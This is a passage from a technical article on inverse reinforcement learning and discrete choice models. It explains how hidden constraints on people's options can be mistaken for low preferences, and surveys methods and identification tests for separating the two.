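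$$P_M(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a' \notin B(s)} \exp\big(\beta Q(s,a')\big) + \sum_{b \in B(s)} \exp\big(\beta Q(s,b)\big)}$$

Each $Q(s,b)$ contains the term $-M$, so the second sum shrinks to zero, leaving the softmax rule for the group that lacks the actions.

When choices have later consequences, people plan ahead, so the proof also has to cover the value of future states. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the value of a state under the softmax rule, counting the bonus for random behaviour, as

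$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{a \in A(s)} \exp\big(\beta Q(s,a)\big)$$

Keeping the disliked actions on the list adds terms to this sum, and those terms also shrink to zero. If they change the value of a state by at most $\varepsilon_M$ in one step, discounting limits the difference over the whole future:

$$\max_s \big|V_M(s) - V_B(s)\big| \le \frac{\varepsilon_M}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $V_M$ is the value for the group with the dislike and $V_B$ is the value for the group without the actions. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the bound is 20 times a number that goes to zero. The values of the remaining actions therefore converge, and so do their probabilities. Because both groups face the same transition function, the probabilities of whole trajectories converge too. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compute the value of a state slightly differently, as an average of the actions' values weighted by their probabilities.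 The result still holds over a finite number of steps, because the probability of a disliked action shrinks much faster than its value falls.

So no amount of data from a fixed environment can separate the two groups. With a reward of −10 for the course, someone in the town would take it about once in 220,000 choices, and the probability of never taking it in a thousand choices would be 99.6%. If the researcher collects a million choices and none is the course, a reward of −20 fits them just as well.

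Some researchers who infer constraints from behaviour write them as rewards from the start. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common model in which every action has a feasibility between 0 and 1. The model adds a multiple of the logarithm of this number to the reward. A fully feasible action gets no extra reward, and an impossible one gets an extra reward of minus infinity.

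Cao and colleagues prove a more general result. Take any behaviour in which every action has some probability, however small. In a fixed environment, the softmax rule predicts exactly that behaviour for the reward function

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log P(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. With $\beta$ at 1, the first term is −13.8 for an action that people take once in a million choices, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this line of results to continuous states and actions.

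Economists have a similar result for shoppers who consider only some of the products on sale. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) proves that, under fairly general assumptions, every model of such shoppers has an equivalent model in which they consider every product and make the same choices. Both models also give the same amount of money needed to compensate each shopper for a change such as a price rise. Both results hold only while the set of products that each shopper considers stays the same.

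### What the equivalence requires

Both groups must face the same transition function. Every state must also have at least one available action, because the softmax rule would otherwise divide by zero. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model a constraint by deleting available actions. If this leaves a state with no actions, they also delete the actions that are certain to lead there, and repeat until no new dead ends appear.

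The features must also be able to express the constraint, which means some combination of weights must lower the reward of the missing actions without changing the reward of the others. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) prove a theorem with a similar condition. If the possible constraints and rewards are weighted sums of the same features, inferring a constraint is an instance of inferring a reward. In their tests on simulated control tasks, ordinary reward inference did as well as or better than specialised methods for inferring constraints.

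The puddle grid meets the condition. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues gave it one feature each for the goal, puddles and all other squares, plus the negatives of these three, but no feature for whether a walker could cross water. Suppose the puddle avoider wouldn't mind the water but uses a wheelchair that gets stuck in it. With a wheelchair that could cross puddles, this person would take the shortest route, even through water, but the model would still predict a detour.

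Scobee and Sastry avoided the same ambiguity by keeping the reward function fixed. They fitted it to people crossing an empty room, then used it to infer constraints from recordings of 16 volunteers crossing the same room with an obstacle on the floor. Their algorithm correctly inferred that something was blocking the middle. If they had also let the rewards vary, a dislike of the middle of the room would have explained the detours equally well.

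### When the environment changes

A constraint and a dislike lead to different predictions when circumstances change. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the shortest path to a goal is worth 10 and runs through a certain square, while the next shortest is worth 9 and avoids it. The observed agents always take the longer path. A learner can explain this by ruling the square out or by giving it a penalty of, say, 1.5. Suppose the longer path's value then drops to 8. With the penalty, the shortest path is worth 8.5, so an agent would take it. If the square is ruled out, the agent would still take the longer path.

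Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on four grids with forbidden squares. They learned penalties and constraints on one version of each grid, then moved both to a version where the goal was worth 2 to 15 times as much and random moves were twice as common. Agents planning with the penalties entered forbidden squares, while those using the constraints learned to stay out.

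In these tests, the obstacle is still present, and the penalty is too weak to reproduce its effect. The problem is the opposite for the people without access to the course, because the penalty remains after the obstacle is removed.

The harm depends on how much the missing option was worth. Suppose the second half of the town had lacked the local job instead, and the fitted reward for it was again −3. Once that job opened to them, the model would predict that 0.2% would take it, when the true figure is 9%. But a system choosing on their behalf would correctly pick the course with either reward function.

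Simulations by Freedman and colleagues show the same pattern. A simulated person crossed a grid with patches of lava by the best path open to them, and a robot inferred the person's rewards from that single path. When the robot's list of the person's options included paths the person lacked, but the person had the best path, the robot performed about as well on average as with the correct list. When the person lacked the best path, the average loss was 0.23, and it rose to 2.06 when the list also left out some paths the person had. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so a few very large losses account for much of that last average.

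One of the bad cases resembles the situation of a deprived person. Both paths open to the simulated person were long and ran through lava, and the person took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list included that path and shorter ones with less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted to travel as far as possible through as much lava as possible, the opposite of what the person wanted.

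### Features that are too coarse

So far, the features have been enough to single out the missing option. But Islam notes that EM clustering is mostly limited to discrete states and small feature sets, and a small set may well not include whether someone has a car. If every distant job requires a car, people without one never take a distant job. A learner whose only feature is the distance to each job will infer that they dislike distance very strongly.

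The error becomes more complicated when people can reach some distant options but not others. Suppose the town has two distant jobs, each worth 2 to everybody, and one of the employers runs a bus. People without cars choose the local job 9% of the time, the job with the bus 24% and the course 67%, and never take the other distant job. The learner's features are each option's quality (1, 2 or 3) and whether it is distant. These are the same for both distant jobs, so the model has to give them the same probability. Its best fit puts a weight of −0.69 on distance, which gives each distant job 12% and matches their combined share of 24%.

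Nobody in the town minds distance, but the model gives distance a weight of 0 for people with cars and −0.69 for people without them. With long enough records, the algorithm would therefore separate a type that dislikes distance from a type that doesn't. The weight of −0.69 halves the odds of choosing anything far away, including places that people without cars can easily reach. If a better distant job opened with its own bus, the model would underestimate how many people without cars would take it.

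The equivalence fails in this example because no weights on these two features can reproduce a split of 24% and 0% between the distant jobs. A researcher who looked at the two jobs separately would see the poor fit. But the algorithm still returns the best reward function that the features allow, which includes a dislike of distance.

### Costs and poor odds

A cost can produce a low-aspiration type even when every option stays open. Suppose the college now admits everyone but charges a fee, and the strain of paying it takes 3 off the value of the course for the poorer half of the town. The course is then worth 0 to them, and they take it 9% of the time. A learner with no data on the fee fits a reward of 0 for the course. If the college waives the fee, the model still predicts 9%, but they would actually take the course 67% of the time.

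This equivalence is exact and doesn't require a reward that falls without limit. It is also harder to notice. A reward of −20 for an option that nobody ever took might make a researcher suspicious. With the fee, people sometimes take the course, and the estimate converges as the data grow, but to the wrong value for what they think of the course itself.

Poor odds of admission have much the same effect. Suppose anyone can apply to the college for free, and a rejected applicant ends the year with something worth 0. Applicants who finished school always get in, and the others get in one time in ten. For the second group, applying is worth a tenth of the course's reward of 3, or 0.3, so they apply 12% of the time. A learner that assumes everyone gets in estimates their reward for the course as 0.3.

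Methods that infer constraints can make a similar mistake. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that they recover both the failure states and the states from which the observed system could no longer avoid failing. A car with weak brakes has to start slowing down far from a cliff, so its record contains no fast driving near the edge. A learner that modeled the brakes incorrectly and could only adjust rewards might attribute this to the driver's unusual fear of heights.

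### Tastes crossed with constraints

People in real populations differ in both tastes and options. Suppose half the people in each group in the original town prefer the local job, valuing it at 2 and the distant one at 1. The town then has two tastes but four patterns of behaviour, and with enough data the algorithm will find four reward types. The number of types can be as high as the number of tastes multiplied by the number of feasible sets, so three tastes and four feasible sets could produce twelve. A researcher who took each type for a separate taste would greatly overstate how much people's tastes differ.

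The algorithm can also merge people with different rewards into one type. Suppose everyone agrees about the jobs, but half the people in each group value the course at 3 and half at 0. Among those without access, the keen and the indifferent behave identically, so the algorithm puts them together. It will also add some people who have access, because someone who values the course at 0 takes it only 9% of the time, and 39% of such people never take it in ten years. The low-aspiration type then mixes people who can't take the course with people who don't care for it, and some people are both. Its fitted reward may be roughly right for the indifferent people but badly wrong for the keen ones who lack access.

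People's tastes may also be related to the options they have. The model in *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) lets the probability of having a particular choice set depend on a person's preference type. Aguiar and Kashaev found signs of this relationship among the cereal buyers, since households with different choice sets also seemed to prefer different brands. They estimated the share each brand would have if every household considered every brand. In one market, accounting for hidden choice sets lowered the estimated share of one brand from 29% to 10% and raised that of another from 17% to 50%.

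Adding constraints to the clustering model doesn't help if all types have to share them. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, fit a reward function to each type and a single set of constraints to everyone. On a small grid with impassable water, they recorded ten paths from an agent that liked grass and ten from one that liked rocks. Their algorithm correctly marked the water as impassable but also marked several ordinary squares that neither agent had reason to visit, mistaking a lack of interest for a constraint. The algorithm treats a square as a possible constraint only if no agent ever entered it. With a similar rule, a model of the town would treat the course as open to everyone, because half the people take it, and would again attribute its absence for the other half to their rewards.

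Data from real shoppers provide evidence that hidden differences in options can be mistaken for differences in taste. *Markov chain Monte Carlo and models of consideration set and parameter heterogeneity* (Chiang, Chib and Narasimhan, 1998) used scanner records from a panel of households and modelled differences in both their tastes and the brands they considered. Ignoring differences in the brands considered overstated the role of preferences and past purchases and understated the effect of marketing, even in a model that allowed tastes to vary. When the model included those differences, differences in taste became considerably less important.

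Chiang and colleagues also found that households with identical tastes responded differently to promotions depending on which brands they considered, as we should expect if a discount has no effect on people who never consider the brand. A model without consideration sets would have to attribute the lack of response to preferences or habit. The scanner data recorded purchases but not which brands a household considered, so the division between tastes and options depends on how Chiang and colleagues modelled the two. Their result is still a direct warning for the clustering algorithms, which let only tastes vary.

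## Mixture models that let constraints vary

Truck drivers keep further back from the vehicle in front than car drivers do, because trucks take longer to stop. A mixture model that lets only rewards vary would put the truck drivers in a type whose reward function favors an empty road. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents MMICRL, a method that instead gives each type its own constraints. All types share one reward function, which the researcher supplies.

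### One reward, several sets of constraints

MMICRL describes a type's constraints with a permissibility function, $\phi(s,a \mid z)$, which gives the probability that type $z$ may take action $a$ in state $s$. The researcher chooses the number of types in advance, and the algorithm creates a simulated agent for each one.

In each round, the simulated agents generate trajectories, and the algorithm fits a density estimator to them. This is a neural network that gives the probability $p(s,a \mid z)$ of finding an agent of type $z$ in state $s$ and taking action $a$. The algorithm then puts each real trajectory in the type that makes it most probable:

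$$z(\tau) = \arg\max_{z} \sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} \log p(s,a \mid z)$$

The method sorts whole trajectories because different kinds of agents often do the same thing at a given moment. It assigns each trajectory entirely to one cluster instead of using responsibilities, which can divide a trajectory among several clusters.

Next, the algorithm compares the recorded actions of each type's members with the actions that the type's simulated agent takes to pursue the shared reward. It makes the recorded actions more permissible and the actions that only the simulated agent takes less permissible. It then retrains the simulated agents to maximize reward within the new constraints, with a bonus for behaving differently from the other types. The rounds continue until the simulated trajectories match the recorded ones.

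In the town with the training course, a simulated person who has the shared tastes and no constraints often takes the course. Half of the real people never do, so MMICRL's estimate of the course's permissibility for their type falls towards zero. A reward-only mixture would group the same people together. But if the college dropped its entry rule, MMICRL would correctly predict that 67% of them would take the course each year, while the reward-only model would still predict almost nobody taking it.

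MMICRL gives the correct answer for this town because everyone in it has the same tastes. If the people who never take the course were free to take it but hated it, their records would look the same, and MMICRL would still infer that something was stopping them.

Qiao and colleagues first tested the method on grids of 49 squares, where each type of agent took the shortest route around the squares that were closed to it. Three grids had two types of agent, and a fourth had three. MMICRL identified the types, and its simulated agents followed nearly the same routes as the recorded ones. Two methods that didn't sort the trajectories found only one set of constraints per grid.

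They then used four kinds of simulated robot. For each kind, one type moved forward and the other backward, with opposite constraints on where they could go. The table gives the share of test runs in which each type broke its constraint.

| Robot | One constraint for both types | MMICRL |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100% and 50% | 0% and 0% |
| Ant | 0% and 67% | 0% and 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% and 100% | 55% and 28% |
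| Walker | 100% and 100% | 31% and 25% |

The first column is unsurprising, because a single constraint can't suit two types whose constraints are opposites. MMICRL did much better, although its swimmers and walkers still broke their constraints often. It also recovered when Qiao and colleagues gave 20% of the recordings random labels in the first round, which is evidence that it can correct sorting mistakes. But none of the robots in the test differed in their rewards. A reward-only mixture could describe the same recordings as coming from one robot rewarded for going forward and another rewarded for going backward.

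The same ambiguity arises in MMICRL's last test, which used a driving simulator built from recordings of highway traffic. One type of driver kept at least 20 metres from other cars and the other at least 40. MMICRL's simulated drivers of the first type always kept more than 20 metres away, and those of the second type mostly kept more than 40. But someone who stays 40 metres back may be driving a truck or may be a nervous driver in a small car. The researchers designed the groups in these tests to differ in their constraints, just as the groups in the reward-clustering benchmarks were designed to differ in their tastes.

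### Shared constraints, several rewards

Shah and colleagues' method, MOCI, makes the reverse assumption that each type has its own reward function and everyone has the same constraints. It calculates responsibilities and updates the reward functions much as ordinary EM does, then searches for constraints. For each state that no agent visited, it calculates how much closing that state would raise the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data). It closes the state with the largest rise and repeats until that rise falls below a threshold.

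Closing an unvisited state can never make the data less probable. The rule is easiest to see for a person who makes $T$ separate choices and never picks option $b$. Deleting $b$ from the list raises the log-likelihood of that person's record by

$$\Delta = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\big(1 - P_t(b)\big)$$

where $P_t(b)$ is the probability that the model gave to $b$ at choice $t$ before the deletion. This is positive whenever the model gave $b$ any chance at all. Without a threshold, the search would therefore close everything that nobody did.

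Suppose nobody in the town takes the course for ten years. Deleting it raises the log-likelihood of each person's record by 10.9 if the model values the course at 3, by 0.94 if it values it at 0, and by 0.05 if it values it at −3. Shah and colleagues mention that earlier work used thresholds between 0.01 and 2. At a threshold of 0.5, a course worth 0 counts as closed, and at a threshold of 2 it counts as open. Choosing a threshold therefore means judging how attractive an option must be before we need a constraint to explain why nobody took it. Shah and colleagues call setting the threshold arguably the most critical step. If it is too high, the method misses real walls, and if it is too low, the method treats squares that the agents merely disliked as walls. Of the four thresholds they tried, the highest, 2, produced the fewest false walls.

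On a grid of 25 squares, MOCI's constraints had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single kind of agent. Each square is either open or closed, so 0.027 means about two-thirds of a square was wrong on average.

The mixture of rewards probably had little to do with this improvement. Shah and colleagues also ran MOCI with one type on 50 data sets that each contained two types of agent, and its error was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 with two types. Adding the second type raised the average log-likelihood of a trajectory from −203.732 to −203.699, which makes each path about 3% more probable. By comparison, a second type made one person's record in the night-class town about ten thousand times as probable. Shah and colleagues report that the gain is statistically significant, but a researcher who didn't already know there were two types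 would have little reason to infer it from a difference this small.

False walls also remained. With two types, an average of about 13% of the squares that MOCI closed were open. When Shah and colleagues enlarged the grid from 25 squares to 100 but kept the number of paths at 20, the rate of false walls rose slightly because the paths covered less of the grid.

Cancer treatment is a proposed application of MOCI. The shared constraints would include toxicity limits and the eligibility criteria for each therapy, while the rewards would represent how a patient weighs living longer against quality of life. The eligibility criteria may be the same for all patients, but not everyone meets them. A patient whose weak kidneys rule out a drug has the same record as a patient who refuses it. Because other patients do get the drug, MOCI would attribute both records to a preference for gentler treatment.

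### Mixtures over the options people consider

Chib and Shimizu (2025), in *Scalable Estimation of Multinomial Response Models with Random Consideration Sets*, apply a Dirichlet process mixture to people's options instead of their rewards. Each person has a hidden set of options that stays the same over time, and chooses from it using the softmax rule. Tastes can also vary between people.

With 101 brands of cereal, there are about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ possible sets, far too many to estimate a probability for each. Chib and Shimizu instead assign people to hidden clusters, and each cluster gives every option a probability of being in a member's set. With enough clusters, the model can reproduce any distribution of sets.

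At each step, the algorithm proposes adding one option to a person's set or removing one from it. It never removes an option the person has chosen. It always accepts removing one they have never chosen, for the same reason that closing an unvisited state never counts against MOCI. It accepts adding an unchosen option with probability $e^{-\Delta}$. For someone in the town whose ten years of records show no course, this probability is 1.8 in 100,000 if the model assigns the course a value of 3, and 39% if it assigns a value of 0.

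These models can treat an available option as missing when the person hasn't chosen it yet. In one simulation, a person could choose options 1, 3 and 4, but not 2, and picked only 1 and 4 in the first ten choices. The model then assigned an 88% probability to option 3 being unavailable. When the person picked option 3 on the eleventh choice, the probability of the correct set rose from 11% to 97%.

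The clusters can reduce this error. In a larger simulation with 100 options, one person had not yet picked a particular option after ten choices. The model still gave that option a fairly high probability of being in the person's set, because people with similar choices had picked it. In the town, this would help someone who was able to take the course but hadn't taken it yet, but not if the model had put that person in a cluster where nobody took the course.

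Chib and Shimizu applied the model to 25,849 cereal purchases by 1,880 households at one American retailer in 2019. In this version, each brand has the same basic appeal to every household, and households' tastes differ only in their sensitivity to price. Suppose a household dislikes raisins. The model can't represent that dislike, so it will tend to treat raisin bran as a cereal the household doesn't consider. This error is the reverse of a low-aspiration type, because it mistakes a dislike for a missing option.

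Accounting for consideration sets reduced differences in taste much less here than in Chiang and colleagues' study. The spread of price sensitivity across households fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. The brands' estimated appeal changed more, with the number of brands that clearly differed from the reference brand falling from 98 to 67 out of 100.

| Model | Same for everyone | Allowed to differ | How an option that one group never took appears |
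|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-only mixtures (EM or Dirichlet process) | Options | Rewards | As a dislike |
| MMICRL (Qiao and colleagues) | Rewards | Constraints | As a constraint |
| MOCI (Shah and colleagues) | Constraints | Rewards | As a dislike, if another group took it |
| Cereal model (Chib and Shimizu) | Appeal of each brand | Options considered, sensitivity to price | Usually as an option not considered |

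### Fitting rewards and constraints together

A mixture model could give each type its own rewards and constraints, but learning both is difficult even for a single agent. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) assume that the reward is known because it is hard to tell whether someone is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward or doing both. Many pairs of reward and constraint produce the same trajectories, so they write that researchers who wanted to learn both would need a way to specify which combinations they prefer.

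A model with both parts free can treat the course as closed to the people in the town who never take it. It then fits their behaviour equally well whether the course is worth 3, −20 or 50, because the value of a closed option has no effect on behaviour. An open course worth −20 fits very slightly worse. So if we choose the best fit, we will conclude that these people can't take the course and learn nothing about whether they want to. We would conclude the same about people who could take it but hated it.

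A threshold like MOCI's changes this, but the result can then depend on the order of the steps. Suppose we extended MOCI so that each type had its own constraints, and set the threshold to 0.05, the value in the 50-data-set test. If the search for constraints ran while the model still valued the course at 3, closing it would gain 10.9, and the algorithm would close it. If the reward step ran first, as it does in MOCI, and lowered the value to −3, closing the course would gain only 0.049, and it would stay open. The same records would produce a constraint group in the first case and a low-aspiration type in the second.

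Liu and colleagues' survey describes a method that avoids the problem by splitting a fitted reward into a task part, which is made as large as possible, and a remainder, which counts as the constraint. The researchers pick the task features by hand. The method would tend to treat the course's low reward as a dislike if they included the course among those features, and as a constraint if they left it out.

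Even when the reward is known, a learner can infer constraints that don't exist. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, point out that a learner which assumes slightly random behaviour expects an agent to visit every reachable state occasionally. It can therefore improve its fit by forbidding every state the agent didn't visit, including safe ones. Liu and colleagues describe another method that does this on purpose, by allowing only mixtures of the recorded behaviour. That may be sensible caution for a robot working near people, but applied to the school leavers, it would mean that neither could ever go to college, because neither had gone.

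A common remedy is to look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour, which means assuming that the attractive options the agent passed up were unavailable and the rest were available. This works only if we know how attractive the options were to that agent.

### What several tasks add

Kim and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Their method learns one shared set of constraints from several tasks in the same environment, given the reward for each task. A robot that only makes sandwiches has no reason to open the dishwasher, so a learner may infer that opening it is forbidden. Recordings of the robot clearing the table would correct this.

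They tested the method on a maze, using recordings of a simulated four-legged robot on ten tasks with different start and end points. A learner trained on only one task inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then averaging them, or taking the maximum, didn't work either. Learning from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real walls.

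Kim and colleagues prove that recovering a constraint exactly can require as many suitable tasks as there are combinations of state and action. Fewer tasks are enough if the aim is only to act safely, on average, in new tasks of the same kind.

The equivalent with people would be to observe the same person before and after a change in the reasons for taking an option. Suppose a local employer offers a bonus worth 6 to anyone who completes the course. People who could always take the course but valued it at −3 now value it at 3, and 67% of them take it each year. People the college won't admit still never take it. The bonus separates the two groups, although it doesn't show how much the excluded people would like the course. Kim and colleagues knew the reward for each task because they had set the tasks. A researcher studying people would have to find a change like the bonus and know that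 it didn't change anyone's options.

### Constraints learned from people with fewer means

Kim and colleagues also assume that every task has the same transition function. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* shows that a learned constraint also covers the states from which failure is inevitable. A driver who avoids crashes has to avoid those states too, as in the example of the car with weak brakes. Those states depend on the car's brakes and steering, so a constraint learned from one car may be wrong for another.

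Something similar can happen with money. Suppose a family's only constraint is that it must pay the rent on time. With no savings, the family would miss the rent within a month if one parent gave up work to retrain, so neither parent ever does. A constraint learned from their records would rule out retraining itself, although a parent in a family with a year's savings could retrain and still pay the rent on time. If the first family received a grant covering a year's rent, a model using the learned constraint would still predict that neither parent would retrain, even though it had correctly attributed their past behaviour to a constraint.

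## What choice data can and cannot separate

A mixture model treats a never-taken option as a dislike or a constraint depending on which of the two its designers allowed to vary. Observed choices can sometimes show which explanation is right, but nearly every such test needs an assumption that the choices alone can't confirm. The simplest test needs one recorded choice, while the most demanding needs records of people who want the same things but choose in different environments.

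### What a single choice proves

If an accurate record shows that someone took the training course in 2024, the course was open to them that year, whatever their tastes. But the record doesn't show that the course was still open to them in 2025, when a grant may have run out, or that it was open to anyone else in the same cluster.

Never seeing an option chosen is much weaker evidence. If a person would take an open option with probability $p$ each time, the probability of $T$ choices without it is $(1-p)^T$. In the town with the course, this falls below 5% after three choices for someone who values the course at 3, after 32 for someone who values it at 0, and after 610 for someone who values it at −3. A short record can therefore rule out that the option was open and attractive, but few records are long enough to rule out that it was open and disliked.

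Records of what people were offered are more useful. An admission letter proves that a college was open to a student who went elsewhere, but Barseghyan and colleagues point out that studies of enrolment may lack data on where students applied and got in. Similarly, studies of hospital choice may not record which hospitals the referring doctor offered.

### Odds among the remaining options

Under the softmax rule, the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) notes that the rule reduces to the classic model of a single choice when the discount factor is zero. An option's value is then just its reward, so removing the course leaves the odds between the two jobs unchanged. This is why both halves of the town took the distant job 2.7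 times as often as the local one.

If two clusters have different odds between the jobs, a missing option can't fully explain the difference. The clusters may have different tastes, or one may face a difficulty such as a long drive. They may also differ only in how consistently they choose, since raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 changes the odds from 2.7 to 7.4 with the same rewards. Equal odds don't show whether a group lacks the course or dislikes it, because a group that could take the course but dislikes it also has odds of 2.7 between the jobs.

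The test can fail when a cluster contains several tastes. Suppose half of each group has the town's original tastes, and the other half values the local job at 2, the distant job at 1 and the course at 0. Among people with all three options, the overall odds of the distant job against the local one are 0.65. Among people without the course, they are 1. Both groups have the same mix of tastes, but the odds differ because the course draws away mostly people who would otherwise take the distant job. Calculating the odds for each person separately is safer, if the records are long enough.

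It can also fail when people plan ahead. Suppose the course is in the distant town, and only people who worked there the year before can enrol. For someone who finished school, the distant job now brings access to the course as well as a wage. If they plan over two years with a discount factor of 0.9, their first-year odds of taking the distant job rise to 7.3. The odds stay at 2.7 for someone the college won't admit, even though the two people have identical tastes and neither can take the course in the first year.

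### A factor that moves options but not tastes

An exclusion restriction is the assumption that some observed factor changes people's options but not their tastes, or the reverse. With such a factor, a researcher can see how choices respond when only options or only tastes change.

Suppose half the people in a town can get to the college, and a new bus route raises this to 80% on the streets it serves. Enrolment on those streets rises from 33% to 53%. So 20 percentage points of enrolment came from 30 points of access:

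$$\frac{\text{change in enrolment}}{\text{change in access}} = \frac{0.20}{0.30} \approx 67\%$$

Two-thirds of the people who gained access took the course, so most of them had wanted it. If they had stayed away because they disliked it, enrolment would hardly have changed. Even without knowing how many people gained access, we could conclude that at least 20% of the residents had wanted the course but lacked access to it.

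The weak point is the claim that the bus changed nothing else. People who like studying may move to streets near the route, and the bus may carry advertisements for the college. It also makes the trip cheaper for people who could already drive, which changes a cost instead of an option. Assigning the change at random would prevent the first problem but not the other two. If enrolment doesn't rise, the people with new access may dislike the course or still be unable to pay the fee. The result applies only to people whose access changed, who may differ from those living beyond the last stop.

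Researchers can also assume the reverse, that a factor affects how attractive an option is but not whether it is available. The employer's bonus, for example, made the course more attractive but no more available. Barseghyan and colleagues say that some researchers use both kinds of factor together to estimate tastes and option sets. They consider such assumptions plausible in some applications but warn that in many others they probably lead to wrong conclusions.

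### Uneven responses to price changes

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, use price and quality changes in a different way. Suppose each unit of price lowers an option's value by $\alpha$, and write $c_j$ for the price of option $j$. If everyone considers every option, the softmax rule gives

$$\frac{\partial P_i}{\partial c_j} = \alpha\beta\,P_i P_j = \frac{\partial P_j}{\partial c_i}$$

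A small rise in the price of option $j$ therefore moves as many people to option $i$ as the same rise in the price of $i$ moves to $j$. If the two responses differ, the model with full consideration is wrong.

For example, people might look at a rival insurance plan only when something prompts them to. Suppose 40% of customers compare their current plan with a rival and the rest stay where they are. The two plans are equally good, so half of those who compare, or 20% of all customers, choose the rival. If the rival's price rises by enough to lower its value by 1, its share falls by 9 points. Now suppose the current plan's price rises by the same amount instead, and this prompts more people to compare, raising their share to 50%. The rival's share then rises by 17 points. If everyone had compared plans from the start, either price rise would have moved 23% of customers.

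The asymmetry appears because a price change alters which options people consider. If the 40% had stayed fixed, each price rise would have moved 9% of customers. Any mixture of fixed option sets gives symmetric responses, because each set contributes a symmetric term and a sum of symmetric terms is symmetric. The test can detect inattention that depends on price, but it would miss the college's entry rule. Aguiar and Kashaev mention work by Allen and Rehbeck showing that some important models of limited consideration can lack the asymmetry.

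An asymmetry can have other causes. For example, someone may resent a price rise on their current plan more than they welcome an equal saving on another. The method also relies on specific assumptions about preferences and attention, and it needs a lot of computation. Barseghyan and colleagues report that Abaluck and Adams-Prassl limited their study of Medicare drug plans to 17 plans to keep the calculations manageable.

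### Three choices from the same hidden set

Aguiar and Kashaev use each person's repeated choices instead of an outside factor. Someone who buys only two cereals, week after week, is probably choosing from just those two, while someone who buys three is probably choosing from a larger set. They prove that three or more choices per person can be enough to recover how common each hidden option set is, and how often people with that set choose each option in it.

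Suppose there are two hidden groups, and we record only whether each person took the course each year. Two years of data are not enough to tell the groups apart. The unknowns are the size of one group and each group's probability of taking the course in each year. That makes five unknowns, but the shares of people with each possible record provide only three independent numbers. With three years of data, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers.

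The proof needs four assumptions besides reliable data on choices:

- Each person's option set stays the same over the period.
- Once we know the option set and the recorded circumstances, a person's choice in one period tells us nothing more about their choice in another.
- Every option in a set has some chance of being chosen.
- The choice probabilities from one option set are never a weighted combination of those from the other sets.

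The last assumption limits how many option sets the method can handle when records are short. Three options can form seven sets, but with three choices per person, the method can handle at most three of them. Researchers therefore need longer records or a reason to believe that most of the sets never occur. The method does allow tastes to differ between people with different option sets, which is realistic if people who can't afford college also tend to want different things.

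Lasting differences in taste violate the second assumption. If two people have the same cereals available and one has always hated raisins, their past choices will help predict their future ones even after we know the option set. Aguiar and Kashaev do give an extension that allows for some further hidden differences. Under the third assumption, a course that a group never takes is outside that group's option set by definition. Repeated choices therefore separate the groups well but don't explain why one group never takes the course.

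### The same wants in different environments

Someone who enrols on a course may enjoy the classes or want the job that the diploma leads to. We could learn more by watching the same person, or someone with the same rewards, in a place where employers ignore the diploma. If they still enrol, they probably enjoy the classes.

Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments can reveal the whole reward function up to a constant. In a single environment, their formula for the reward contains a free function $v$, which can shift value between the present and the future. With two environments, the formula must give the same reward in both:

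$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log P_1(a \mid s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1\sum_{s'}p_1(s' \mid s,a)\,v_1(s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log P_2(a \mid s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2\sum_{s'}p_2(s' \mid s,a)\,v_2(s')$$

Each combination of state and action gives one such equation, and the unknowns are the values of $v_1$ and $v_2$ in each state. The environments may differ in their transition probabilities or in how heavily people discount the future.

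Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a checkable condition. With $|S|$ states, the data identify the reward up to a constant exactly when $2|S|-1$ of the equations are independent. For example, with 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 equations in 20 unknowns, and 19 of the equations must be independent. The check uses only the transition probabilities and discount factors, so researchers can run it before collecting any choices.

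They also prove that no number of environments is enough if the state includes something that changes regardless of what anyone does or what else happens, such as the weather. If people simply like sunny days, that preference doesn't affect their choices, because no action brings more sunshine. Missing it does no harm when predicting choices, but it matters if we want to know whether people were happier in one year than in another.

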